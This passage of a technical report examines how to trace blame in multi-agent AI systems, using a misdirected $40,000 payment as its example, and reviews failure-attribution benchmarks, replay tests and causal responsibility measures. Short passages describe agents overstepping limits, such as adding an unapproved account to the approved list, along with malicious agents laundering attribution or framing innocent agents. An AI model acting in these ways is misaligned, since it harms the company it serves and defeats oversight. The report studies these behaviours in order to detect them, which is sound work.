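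One way to protect owners' privacy is to identify agents only after something goes wrong. Under Chocron and colleagues' method, agents disclose nothing about their owners in ordinary use. The search takes place within the provider, and the body that requested it doesn't see unrelated sessions. Another way is selective disclosure, which uses cryptography to prove one fact without revealing others. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that proves it has sufficient funds without revealing the balance. In principle, an agent could use the same technique to prove that a registered person is behind it without naming that person.

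Both replies reduce the exposure, but someone still holds the link between agent and owner. Searching on demand also creates privacy risks. The provider has to keep records of its customers' sessions and, when a request arrives, run a classifier over every session in the time window, nearly all of them innocent. A false match could cast suspicion on an innocent customer. Chocron and colleagues therefore want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies, limit how many each can make, log the requests and review every match before acting on it.

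For agents that act for private individuals, identification on demand still seems better than a universal identifier, because most of these agents will never be involved in an incident. The objection to a universal identifier is much weaker for a business. The payments company already identifies itself to its bank, so if each of its agents had a separate key, the bank could tell which agent made a transfer and would learn almost nothing about anyone's private life.

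## How well can the faulty agent and step be found from a log?

An investigator who knows that worker B sent the $40,000 still has to find out where the payment went wrong, and a real log can have more than a hundred steps. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether a language model can find the mistake. They give the model the log of a failed task and ask which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. They call this failure attribution, and they call the model a judge.

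### The earliest mistake that mattered

Most of this work builds on Who&When, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) from 2025. Its definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Write τ for a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one, let the run continue, and call the result τ(i,t). The original action was a decisive error if the replacement turns failure into success:

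Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

Several actions may meet this condition, so the benchmark's answer is the earliest of them:

(i\*, t\*) = the pair with Δ(i,t) = 1 and the smallest t

Here is a short log from the honest-error version of the payments case, where the invoice comes from a supplier called Harland Foods.

| Step | Action | Would a correct action here have saved the payment? |
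|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner gives worker A the invoice | The planner made no error |
| 2 | Worker A looks up Harland Freight and finds account 2208 | Yes: the right number would have gone to worker B |
| 3 | Worker A sends 2208 to worker B | No new error |
| 4 | Worker B prepares the transfer | No new error |
| 5 | The checker approves it without comparing the suppliers' names | Yes: a refusal would have sent worker A back to the list |
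| 6 | Worker B sends $40,000 | No new error |

Steps 2 and 5 are both decisive errors, and the benchmark's answer is worker A at step 2. This answer leaves out the checker, although the checker could have prevented the loss. How to share responsibility between worker A and the checker is a separate problem. The answer also depends on what counts as a correct action. If worker B's job included comparing names, step 4 would be a decisive error too.

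### Where the labels come from

Who&When contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 of the logs each come from a different system created by a program called CaptainAgent, and the other 58 all come from one system, Magentic-One.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each log. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of expert time per log, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels. They settled on the final labels over several rounds by reading the logs, but did not test them by correcting the chosen step and running the task again. The benchmark's "ground truth" is therefore careful expert opinion about whether the task would have succeeded with that step corrected.

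Suppose that in 20% of logs two steps are equally defensible, but only one is labeled correct. A flawless judge would pick the other step in half of those logs, so it would score 90%. Doubtful labels can't explain a score of 14%, but they could easily account for a difference of a few points between two good methods. In the Magentic-One set, one log changes the score by 1.7 points.

Other projects have reported more agreement. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs, and at least two of them agreed on 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the much longer programming runs. Agreement between two out of three people is a fairly weak standard, though. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement as inherent to the problem and offers a benchmark that accepts several expert views of the same failure. This seems the better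 approach for an investigation, because nobody should base an accusation on a log that experts interpret differently.

### Three ways to read a log

The creators of Who&When tried three methods:

- **Whole log at once.** The judge reads everything and names an agent and a step. This takes one call to the model.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on, and stops when it thinks it has reached the error. A 64-step log can take 64 calls, and one false alarm early on ends the search.
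- **Binary search.** The judge says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half. A 64-step log takes six calls, but the judge can't recover from a wrong turn. If it chose the right half 90% of the time, it would get all six choices right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

The best average accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent, by reading the whole log at once, and 14.2% for identifying the step, by reading step by step. These averages cover both sets of logs and two settings, one where the judge had the correct answer to the original task and one where it didn't. Having the answer makes the job easier because the judge can look for the point where the agents departed from it. An investigator may know the correct answer in some incidents, such as which account the supplier uses, but in many others nobody does.

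Later papers don't all use the same setting, so their headline scores aren't directly comparable. *BLADE* (2026) shows how to compare methods fairly. Every method received the same task and log, none had the reference answer, and the researchers removed any data that revealed where someone had planted an error.

### How far a judge gets without reading

A judge can also score well by favoring the positions in a log that are most often labeled faulty. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares published results with rules that ignore the log's contents, such as "always name the first step".

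| Step accuracy on Who&When | CaptainAgent logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three rules that read nothing | 16% (first step) | 12% (last step) |
| Original 2025 results | 26% | 9% |
| Best published result they found | 52% | 28% |

The published results may differ in what information the judge had, so each is best compared with the rule at the top of its column. On the Magentic-One logs, the original result was worse than always naming the last step. The best later systems do clearly better than the rules, so they must be using information from the log.

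The problem is much worse on other logs. Naagarajan and Streif tested agents that handle airline and retail customers. In most failures the agent gave up, and by convention the step where it gave up was labeled as the faulty one. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three of these sets of logs, and none of the methods they tested on those sets did better. They then checked all 596 failed runs of one agent for a step that had made the goal impossible to reach, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). On failures with such a step, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

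The scoring formula can also make a judge look better than it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark called Aegis (unrelated to the tool-call checker of that name), in which the judge must name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on F1, the combination of precision and recall described earlier, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent. A company deciding which agents to suspend would not see that difference in the F1 scores.

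### Planted errors and trained judges

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to the original benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly, planted an error at one step and let the agents continue. They kept the run only if the error made it fail, according to *ReCast* (2026).

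Planted errors also provide training data. *AgenTracer* used them, along with replay, to train a small judge with 8 billion parameters, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on the original Who&When. For *StepFinder* (2026), a language model wrote new failures by inventing a different root cause for a failed run.

A problem with planted errors is that they can be recognizable as planted. Xu and Gao studied 311 runs from *Who&When Pro* in which an agent plays a text game. A simple classifier that scored each step using only that step's words found the error in all 311. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error because of how the benchmark's creators had resumed the run.

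On the same runs, GPT-4.1 found the right step 58.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 56.3%. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%, but they had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, leaving the error unchanged, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9.

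This doesn't show that *AgenTracer* or *StepFinder* has the same weakness, since Xu and Gao tested neither. But Xu and Gao's results on another benchmark, AFTraj, are a further reason for caution. On AFTraj, each method read a run turn by turn and had to raise an alarm at the first faulty turn.

| Method | Planted errors found | Natural failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that sees only the current turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% |
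| Trained classifier that reads a model's activations | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1, without special training | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without special training | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The trained classifiers score well on planted errors but poorly on natural ones. The type of task may explain some of the gap, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other work. Still, a company choosing a judge for real incidents should give much more weight to the results on natural errors, in the right-hand column.

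### Testing a diagnosis by running it again

A judge's answer is a claim about what would have happened if the step had been different, so investigators can test it by changing that step and rerunning the rest.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents. A language model proposes three small corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but it re-executed runs only for programming tasks. For the other three kinds of task, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, it predicted the outcome. The method also needs a verifier to check whether the final result is right.

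A successful repair doesn't show that the original step was a mistake. Someone could fix the payment by putting the right account number into worker B's transfer at step 4. Worker B would then count as responsible, even though it copied the number it received.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model decide again at a given step, without giving it a better answer, and continues the run from there. It repeats this many times to measure how often the harm recurs. Suppose worker A confuses the two suppliers half the time, the checker misses a wrong account 60% of the time, and all the other steps always go the same way.

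| Redo the run from | Chance that the money still goes astray |
|---|---|
| Step 1 or 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% |
| Step 3, 4 or 5 | 60% |
| Step 6 | 100% |

Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2, although the planner did nothing wrong, because redoing step 1 also redoes worker A's lookup. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference, which here is step 5, the checker's approval. If six of ten reruns from step 5 ended badly, the 95% interval for the rate of bad outcomes would be roughly 31% to 83%, clearly below the 100% at step 6. Shah has validated the method only on small artificial examples with known answers.

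The choice of definition can therefore change which agent gets the blame. Naagarajan and Streif use a third definition, the first action after which the goal can no longer be reached.

| Definition | Answer in the payments case |
|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction saves the payment (Who&When) | Worker A, step 2 |
| Latest step where deciding again could save it (Shah) | Checker, step 5 |
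| First action that puts the goal out of reach (Naagarajan and Streif) | Worker B, step 6 |

All three answers fit the same facts, and a judge using the wrong definition would look bad at the task. Naagarajan and Streif found some evidence of this when they told one judge that, for an agent that gives up, the decisive step is the one where it gives up. The judge's accuracy on a set of airline failures rose from 41% to 85%.

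### Current models on a replay test

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a judge by whether its correction works, without using labels. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer and collected 62 failed runs in which small models mishandled refunds, product recalls or stock records. The runs averaged 66 steps. The judge was given the whole run and told that it had failed, but not why or what the right result was. It had to name a step and one replacement action.

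The software restored the state before that step, replaced the action, and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, it also ran five continuations with the original action, since an agent may succeed on a second try anyway. If 5 of 5 continuations succeed with the correction and 1 of 5 succeeds with the original action, the judge scores 80 points for that failure.

Across 13 models, the average score ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9. None of the differences between models remained significant after statistical correction, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort, so the scores don't establish a ranking. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model could produce a repair. These scores also can't be compared with the 14.2% on Who&When, because they measure something else.

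One case shows how a label could mislead. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models corrected the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations. Two other models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order, which worked three times out of five. If the label had named step 43, changing step 34 would have been marked wrong even though it was useful. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, though it had succeeded three times out of five with its original action.

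GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run had gone wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards, but 30.6 when it watched the same runs live and could intervene once to prevent the failure.

Replay on this scale is possible because the retailer is simulated and every state can be recovered. Restoring a real system is harder, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses the separate problem of establishing which rebuilt situations are close enough to the original to analyse. The payments company would also need a mock bank so that a replay doesn't send another $40,000.

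### What the benchmarks leave out

These tests mostly concern unintentional mistakes, and nobody in them tries to mislead the judge with a false explanation. Du and Chen point out that attribution methods assume the log is intact.

They also start from a failed task, but an agent can cause harm while completing its task. Suppose account 2208 really is the supplier's new account, but the checker refuses it because nobody has approved it yet. Worker B adds it to the approved list without permission, and the supplier gets its money. Worker B broke a rule, but the task succeeded, so Z(τ) = 0. Then Δ(i,t) = 0 for every step, and the run contains no decisive error. The definition can therefore miss the kind of overreach that METR documented. An investigator could redefine Z so that breaking the rule counts as failure, but she would have to know which rule to look for.

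The cause may not be in the log. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. In the bad-configuration version of the payments case, a judge that must name an agent will name one that did not cause the failure. Better records help with some of these cases. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes TraceElephant, a benchmark that includes the context each agent saw at every step. Canale and Soulis cite the paper's finding that full traces and reproducible environments improve attribution.

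A judge can also investigate beyond the log. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes one that could run code and tests to decide whether a failed programming task was the agent's fault or a defect in the task. Its best version reached an agreement score (κ) of 0.833 with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.929. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failures to defects in the task.

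### Debugging and accusation

These methods are already useful for debugging. With four agents, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a judge that identifies the faulty agent about half the time saves work, and a wrong guess wastes a few minutes of a developer's time. A shortlist is even more useful, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) develops methods that return a stretch of the log likely to contain the error instead of a single step. Agreement between judges also helps. In *ReplayRCA*, corrections at the step that other models chose most often gained 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for corrections elsewhere.

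At 53.5% accuracy, a judge names the wrong agent nearly half the time. A judge may also change its answer when asked again. GPT-6 Luna, given the same 62 failures twice, chose the same step only 74% of the time. The company could reasonably use a judge's answer to decide where to start a replay, but it needs much more evidence than one reading of the log to suspend an agent or blame its vendor.

Even a successful replay wouldn't prove misconduct. It might show that the money would have arrived if worker A had looked up the right supplier, but the company would still need worker A's instructions from the time and evidence of what the agent could see when it chose between the two Harlands.

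## How is responsibility divided when several agents contributed?

In the Harland log, a correct action by either worker A or the checker would have saved the payment, but only worker A would count as responsible under the Who&When benchmark. If one vendor supplied the workers and another the checker, the company will also want to know how much each agent contributed to the loss.

### The but-for test and where it fails

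The usual first question is whether the harm would have happened without a given event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes this but-for test as standard in the law. In the Harland log, both errors are but-for causes.

The test can fail when something else would have caused the same harm. Here are three new versions of the payments case, in all of which account 2208 is the wrong account:

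- **Double order.** Two copies of worker B each order the bank to pay $40,000 to account 2208. The orders arrive in the same batch, and the bank merges duplicates and pays once.
- **Standby.** One copy of worker B sends the order. A second copy will send the same order at five o'clock if the bank hasn't confirmed the payment by then. The bank confirms it at 4:52, so the second copy does nothing.
- **Chain.** Worker A supplies the account number, the checker approves it and worker B sends the money. The payment can't happen without all three.

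In the chain case, all three agents' actions are but-for causes. In the double-order case, neither order is, because the other would have been enough. In the standby case, the order that moved the money isn't a but-for cause either, because the second copy would have sent another. If we relied on this test alone, we would have to conclude that no agent's action caused the loss in the last two cases.

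The double-order case is an example of overdetermination, in which two or more causes of a harm were present and each would have been enough alone. Sardianos and colleagues call deliberately creating such a case "attribution laundering", and one of HANSARD's live indicators is meant to catch it.

### Holding some facts fixed

Halpern discusses a well-known example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet most of us would say that she broke the bottle, because her rock hit it and his didn't.

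Halpern's definition turns that answer into a test. We imagine that Suzy didn't throw, but we keep the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause.

More generally, let X be the suspected event or set of events, φ the harm, and W some other facts that we hold fixed. X is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X and φ both happened.
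2. For some choice of W, changing X while holding W at its actual values prevents φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Halpern writes the second condition as (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. This means that, under a model M of how the events depend on each other and in the background situation u, the outcome φ would not have occurred if X had taken a different value x′ while W kept its actual value w. If W is empty, this is the but-for test.

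In the standby case, we remove the first copy's order but hold fixed that the second copy sent nothing. The money then stays in the account, so the first copy's order was a cause. The second copy's inaction was not a cause.

In the double-order case, we can't hold the second copy's inaction fixed, because it did send an order. The loss still happens if we remove only one order, but not if we remove both. The cause is therefore the pair of orders, and each order is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". In the chain case, we don't need to hold anything fixed to show that each step is a cause.

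Halpern defends the standby test on the grounds that what matters is what actually happened, even if the test describes a situation that couldn't have occurred because the second copy was ready to act. Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, also let the investigator imagine changes to other events, such as Billy not throwing. That allowed more flexibility but led to a series of counterexamples.

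Halpern claims that his definition is useful, not that he has proved it right. The choice of definition can greatly affect how responsibility is divided. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested definitions of cause on a card game called Goofspiel. The modified definition often violated two properties that the researchers wanted for agents acting in sequence. Correcting for this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

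### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A list of causes doesn't show how close each one came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this by finding k, the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on a given event. The event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if it isn't a cause.

The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In the double-order case, one order would have to disappear before the other became decisive, so each order has a degree of 1/2.

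In the chain case, each of the three agents has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of the harm. To use them to divide a $40,000 bill, the company would also have to choose a rule for converting them into shares.

Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a separate measure that accounts for what an agent knew. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given the probabilities of the situations it might have been in when it acted. Suppose worker A receives an email announcing new bank details, and 1 in 50 such emails is forged. If worker A accepts a forged one, its degree of responsibility for the loss may be 1, but its degree of blame is 1/50 × 1 = 0.02. If warning signs in the email raised the chance of forgery to 1 in 2, its degree of blame would be 0.5.

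Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know. Their measures also leave out intent and the available alternatives, so they can't determine moral responsibility on their own.

### Dividing the effect with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each agent a share of the responsibility. If we remove the agents one at a time in a random order, the agent whose removal finally prevents the harm gets the credit for preventing it. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

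Let v(S) be the probability that removing the agents in set S prevents the harm. With n agents, agent i's value is the following sum over every set S that doesn't include i:

Shapley(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i together) − v(S)]

In the double-order case, removing the first agent doesn't prevent the harm, but removing the second does. Each copy of worker B comes second in half of the possible removal sequences, so each gets ½ of the responsibility. In the chain case, removing any one agent prevents the harm, and each comes first in a third of the sequences, so each gets ⅓.

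The calculation for the standby case is the same as for the double order. Removing either copy alone doesn't prevent the harm, but removing both does. Each copy therefore gets ½, even though one sent the money and the other did nothing.

This result is useful if the company wants to prevent the next loss, because both copies were prepared to pay the wrong account and the company has to fix both. But it is wrong as an account of which copy moved the money.

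*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility when outcomes depend partly on chance, and proves that it has desirable properties such as fairness and consistency. But *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compared several methods and concluded that none is best, because the properties people want conflict with each other.

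### HANSARD's synergy residual

HANSARD uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility but reports it alongside a measure called the synergy residual, which compares removing all the agents together with removing them one at a time:

ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one) / effect of removing all agents

| | Double order | Standby | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
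| Effect of removing each agent alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect of removing all of them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy residual | (1 − 0)/1 = 1 | (1 − 0)/1 = 1 | (1 − 3)/1 = −2 |

A residual near 1 means no individual agent was decisive but the group was. Attribution laundering, in which someone adds redundant agents to escape suspicion, should therefore raise the residual. A residual of 0 or below means individual agents could have prevented the harm. Sardianos and colleagues warn against reading 1 − ρ as the individuals' share of the harm.

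The residual is the same in the double order and the standby case, because removing agents has the same effects in both. The same is true of any other measure calculated only from those effects, including the Shapley value.

HANSARD also reports the number of agents whose inaction the investigator had to hold fixed to establish a cause, and this does separate the two cases. In the standby case, the investigator finds that the sender was a cause by holding one agent's inaction fixed. In the double-order case, HANSARD finds no cause because its test removes only one event or agent at a time. HANSARD would then report that the search found no cause within its limits, which doesn't clear the agents.

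The residual may also miss laundering when another agent is necessary. Suppose two copies of worker A each supply the wrong account number, and only worker B can send the money. Removing either copy alone has no effect, but removing worker B prevents the loss. The residual is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, the same as if one agent had caused the loss alone. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in mixed cases like this, and they haven't tested it in simpler cases either.

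### How Audita grades the agents

Du and Chen's Audita combines Halpern's definition with a check for commands that never took effect. It has three steps:

1. **Discard.** Each message in Audita's record states its intended effect. If the effect never occurred, or didn't contribute to the harm, Audita drops the message.
2. **Grade.** Audita looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages that meet Halpern's definition. Each set gets a grade of 1/(size of the cause set + size of the fixed set), and each agent gets the highest grade of any set containing one of its messages.
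3. **Confirm by replay.** Audita runs the episode again without the messages in the cause set, while holding the fixed set at its recorded values. If the risk of harm doesn't fall by a margin chosen in advance, Audita doesn't report the cause.

The first step matters when the log is misleading. Suppose the two orders in the double-order case arrived an hour apart, and the bank paid the first and rejected the second as a duplicate. The log would still contain two identical orders, but Audita would drop the second because that order moved no money.

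Here are the results of the different methods, with the formula in the second step worked out by hand:

| Method | Double order | Standby (sender, standby copy) | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No cause | No cause | All three agents |
| Halpern's definition | Both orders together | The sender's order | Each agent's step |
| Audita's formula | 1/(2 + 0) = ½ each | 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and 0 | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 each |
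| Shapley value | ½ each | ½, ½ | ⅓ each |

Taking the highest grade prevents worker B from reducing its responsibility by splitting one order into three messages, because the number of messages doesn't change its grade.

Audita then adds a test of conduct based on negligence law. It checks which duties each agent had, whether the agent broke one, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. Under this test, an agent is culpable only if it both broke a duty and was a cause. In the chain case, worker B would have a grade of 1 but wouldn't be culpable if its only duty was to copy the number accurately. Audita would also label it a "conduit", an agent that passed on an error without adding to it.

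### Does a degree of responsibility survive?

Du and Chen present their formula as a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues use the same definition of cause, Halpern's modified one, but say the degree no longer applies. In Chockler and Halpern's formula, k counts the facts that the investigator changes from their actual values. The modified definition doesn't allow any such changes outside the suspected cause, so k would always be 0 and every cause would get a degree of 1.

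The old formula can't be used unchanged. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that the original degree of responsibility assumed each cause was a single event. Under the modified definition, the cause in the double-order case is a pair of events.

Du and Chen's method counts both members of the pair. The old method needs one change to make an order decisive, which gives 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In theirs, the cause set has two members and there are no fixed facts, which gives 1/(2 + 0) = ½. The two methods agree in cases like this, so Du and Chen's still gives a useful degree of responsibility.

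The standby case is less clear. Audita's formula adds 1 for holding the second copy's inaction fixed, so the sender gets ½. But that inaction is what actually happened, so under the old rule, read literally, k = 0 and the sender gets 1. Chockler and Halpern also mention a refinement that excludes unreasonable scenarios, such as one where a standby agent is ready but doesn't act. With that refinement, we would also have to change the agent's readiness, so the old rule would give ½ too.

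Du and Chen prove that the fixed set can always be empty in the kind of causal model they tested, so the grade is 1 divided by the size of the cause set. Their experiments therefore don't show whether adding the size of the fixed set gives sensible answers.

I would prefer an investigator to report both sizes instead of only the grade. The double order (2 + 0) and the standby case (1 + 1) both get a grade of ½, but two agents acted in the first and only one in the second.

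### Audita's tests on live agents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language-model agents solving school maths problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and generated three sets of 480 cases. For each method, they measured the total difference between its grades and the reference grades, which they call responsibility error.

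| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties and the correct maths answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties but no answers | 0.159 |

The version without the answer key is the important one for investigators. Its error was about a quarter of the judge's, but it beat the Shapley value by a smaller margin. The results varied between the three sets, with standard deviations of 0.030 for Audita and 0.042 for Shapley.

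The experiment also showed that blaming a single agent is often wrong. In 138 of 145 harmful incidents, a solver and the aggregator jointly caused the harm. The solver made a mistake, and the aggregator would have prevented the harm if it had done its duty.

But the reference grades include the same duties that Audita uses. Without those duties, Audita's error was no lower than that of the method that removes one step at a time. So the benefit came mainly from knowing what each agent was supposed to do, information the other methods didn't have. A company would have to write down those duties before an incident, and its choice of duties would affect the verdict.

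Audita's advantage over Shapley also depended on the model running the agents. With Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, Shapley's error was 0.041 and Audita's was 0.111. Audita did better than Shapley with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, though the Llama test had only 25 usable incidents. All three are older open models, so a current model might also be a better judge than the one in the table.

Audita's lead disappeared when it couldn't rerun the episode. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the language-model judges.

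### CulpaBench

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated factory with several robots. The software can run each incident again exactly, so it can calculate the reference grades without asking people for their opinions. The main tests used 300 versions of each of five situations:

- **Redundancy:** two agents each send a command that is enough to cause an accident.
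- **Inert twin:** the messages are the same, but a lockout prevents the second command from taking effect.
- **Preemption:** another agent stops a dangerous command, and a later command causes the accident.
- **Omission:** a supervisor fails to send a required halt.
- **Chain:** one agent makes a dangerous decision and others pass it on.

| Situation | Audita | Judge reading the whole log | Removing one command | Shapley value |
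|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Inert twin | 0 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Chain | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | 0 | 0.303 | 0.433 | 0.452 |

In the redundancy case, the correct grades are ½ and ½. Removing either command alone doesn't prevent the accident, so a method that tests one command at a time gives both agents 0. Its total error is ½ + ½ = 1.

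The inert twin case shows why an investigator needs evidence about physical effects. Its messages are identical to the redundancy case's, so a judge that reads only the messages must give both the same answer. Audita distinguished them because its record also showed whether the second command had taken effect.

Du and Chen also created 300 accidents that no agent had caused. Audita blamed nobody in any of them, but the language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This is a serious problem in cases like the bad-configuration version of the payment. The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, and newer models might do better. Even so, a company should test its own judge on accidents that no agent caused before relying on it.

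Audita's perfect scores show that it computes its own measure correctly, but not that the measure is the right one, because the reference grades come from the same theory of responsibility, calculated by separate software. Without duties, Audita's average error was 0.367, worse than the judge's 0.303.

The situations are also only partly realistic. Du and Chen based the benchmark on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those accidents was overdetermined. When several things had gone wrong, the accident would not have happened without all of them. Du and Chen added overdetermined cases because legal and philosophical theories treat them as hard. That seems reasonable for software agents, which companies can copy easily, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often such cases occur.

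Computing time may limit the method too. Calculating exact grades took 0.92 seconds with 8 messages that might have contributed, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. The time roughly doubles with each additional message, so 30 messages would take about 47 days at that rate.

### Responsibility for doing nothing

An omission leaves no message for an investigator to remove, so Audita adds a variable for each required action that an agent didn't take. It then reruns the episode with the action included to test whether the omission mattered.

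Suppose the checker must phone the supplier before approving new bank details, but doesn't. Worker B's transfer and the missing call were both necessary for the loss, so each has a grade of 1. Only the checker broke a duty, so only it is culpable.

Without a list of duties, there would be no obvious limit on who could be held responsible for failing to act. The planner, the finance manager and the bank also failed to phone the supplier, and a call from any of them might have saved the payment. This is a good reason to include duties in an investigation, even though the result then depends on whoever wrote them.

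Other methods often miss an agent whose fault was failing to act. Du and Chen tested 74 further incidents in which a robot struck a maintenance worker because a supervisor hadn't stopped the machine. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the silent supervisor as a possible culprit. In the Who&When logs, 58.7% of runs had a verifier or coordinator that stayed silent during the decisive error and wasn't labelled as the culprit. Du and Chen identified these agents from their role names, so some may not have had a duty to intervene.

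### When a replay gives different results

Du and Chen found that running several replays on a server at once can change the results, even with the same model, random seeds and tools, because it changes the order of some calculations. If another company hosts the model, the investigator may not control any of these conditions.

Audita then runs many replays with and without the suspected cause and compares how often the harm occurs. With n replays of each kind and a permitted error rate of α, it requires the observed difference to exceed the chosen margin by twice the following amount:

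ε = √[ln(4/α) / (2n)]

For an error rate of 5% and 100 replays of each kind, ε is about 0.148. If the company wants evidence that removing the forged email reduces the risk of a wrong payment by at least 10 percentage points, the observed reduction has to be at least 10 + 2 × 14.8, or about 40 points. It would have to be at least about 76 points with 20 replays of each kind, and about 19 points with 1,000.

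More replays don't help if the model has changed since the incident, so Audita also reports how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones. Sardianos and colleagues say that an investigator shouldn't claim a cause at all when a provider may have changed the model without notice. The payments company could then still say that the forged email probably misled worker A, but it should present this as a hypothesis.

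### Framing an agent that followed the rules

A malicious agent can make the harm depend on an innocent agent's routine message, as described earlier. An honest replay will then confirm that the message was a cause, and only Audita's separate test of conduct protects the innocent agent from blame.

Du and Chen tried two general strategies of this kind in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent's involvement rose to 1 in every incident, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it hadn't broken a duty. If the company had suspended agents based only on their causal grades, it would have suspended an innocent agent every time.

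Audita can also look for whoever created the situation. It compares each agent's behaviour with the company's declared standard to determine which departures made the innocent agent's action decisive. It identified the attacker in all 600 incidents. In another 330, the attacker's plan also cast suspicion on an agent that had a good reason for departing from the standard. Audita identified the attacker in these incidents too, and cleared the other agent.

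These results are encouraging, but Du and Chen derived the attacks from their own proofs, so the tests mainly check that the software behaves as the proofs predict. A real attacker might find a strategy they didn't consider, or break a rule that nobody had written down.

### What a record can't prove

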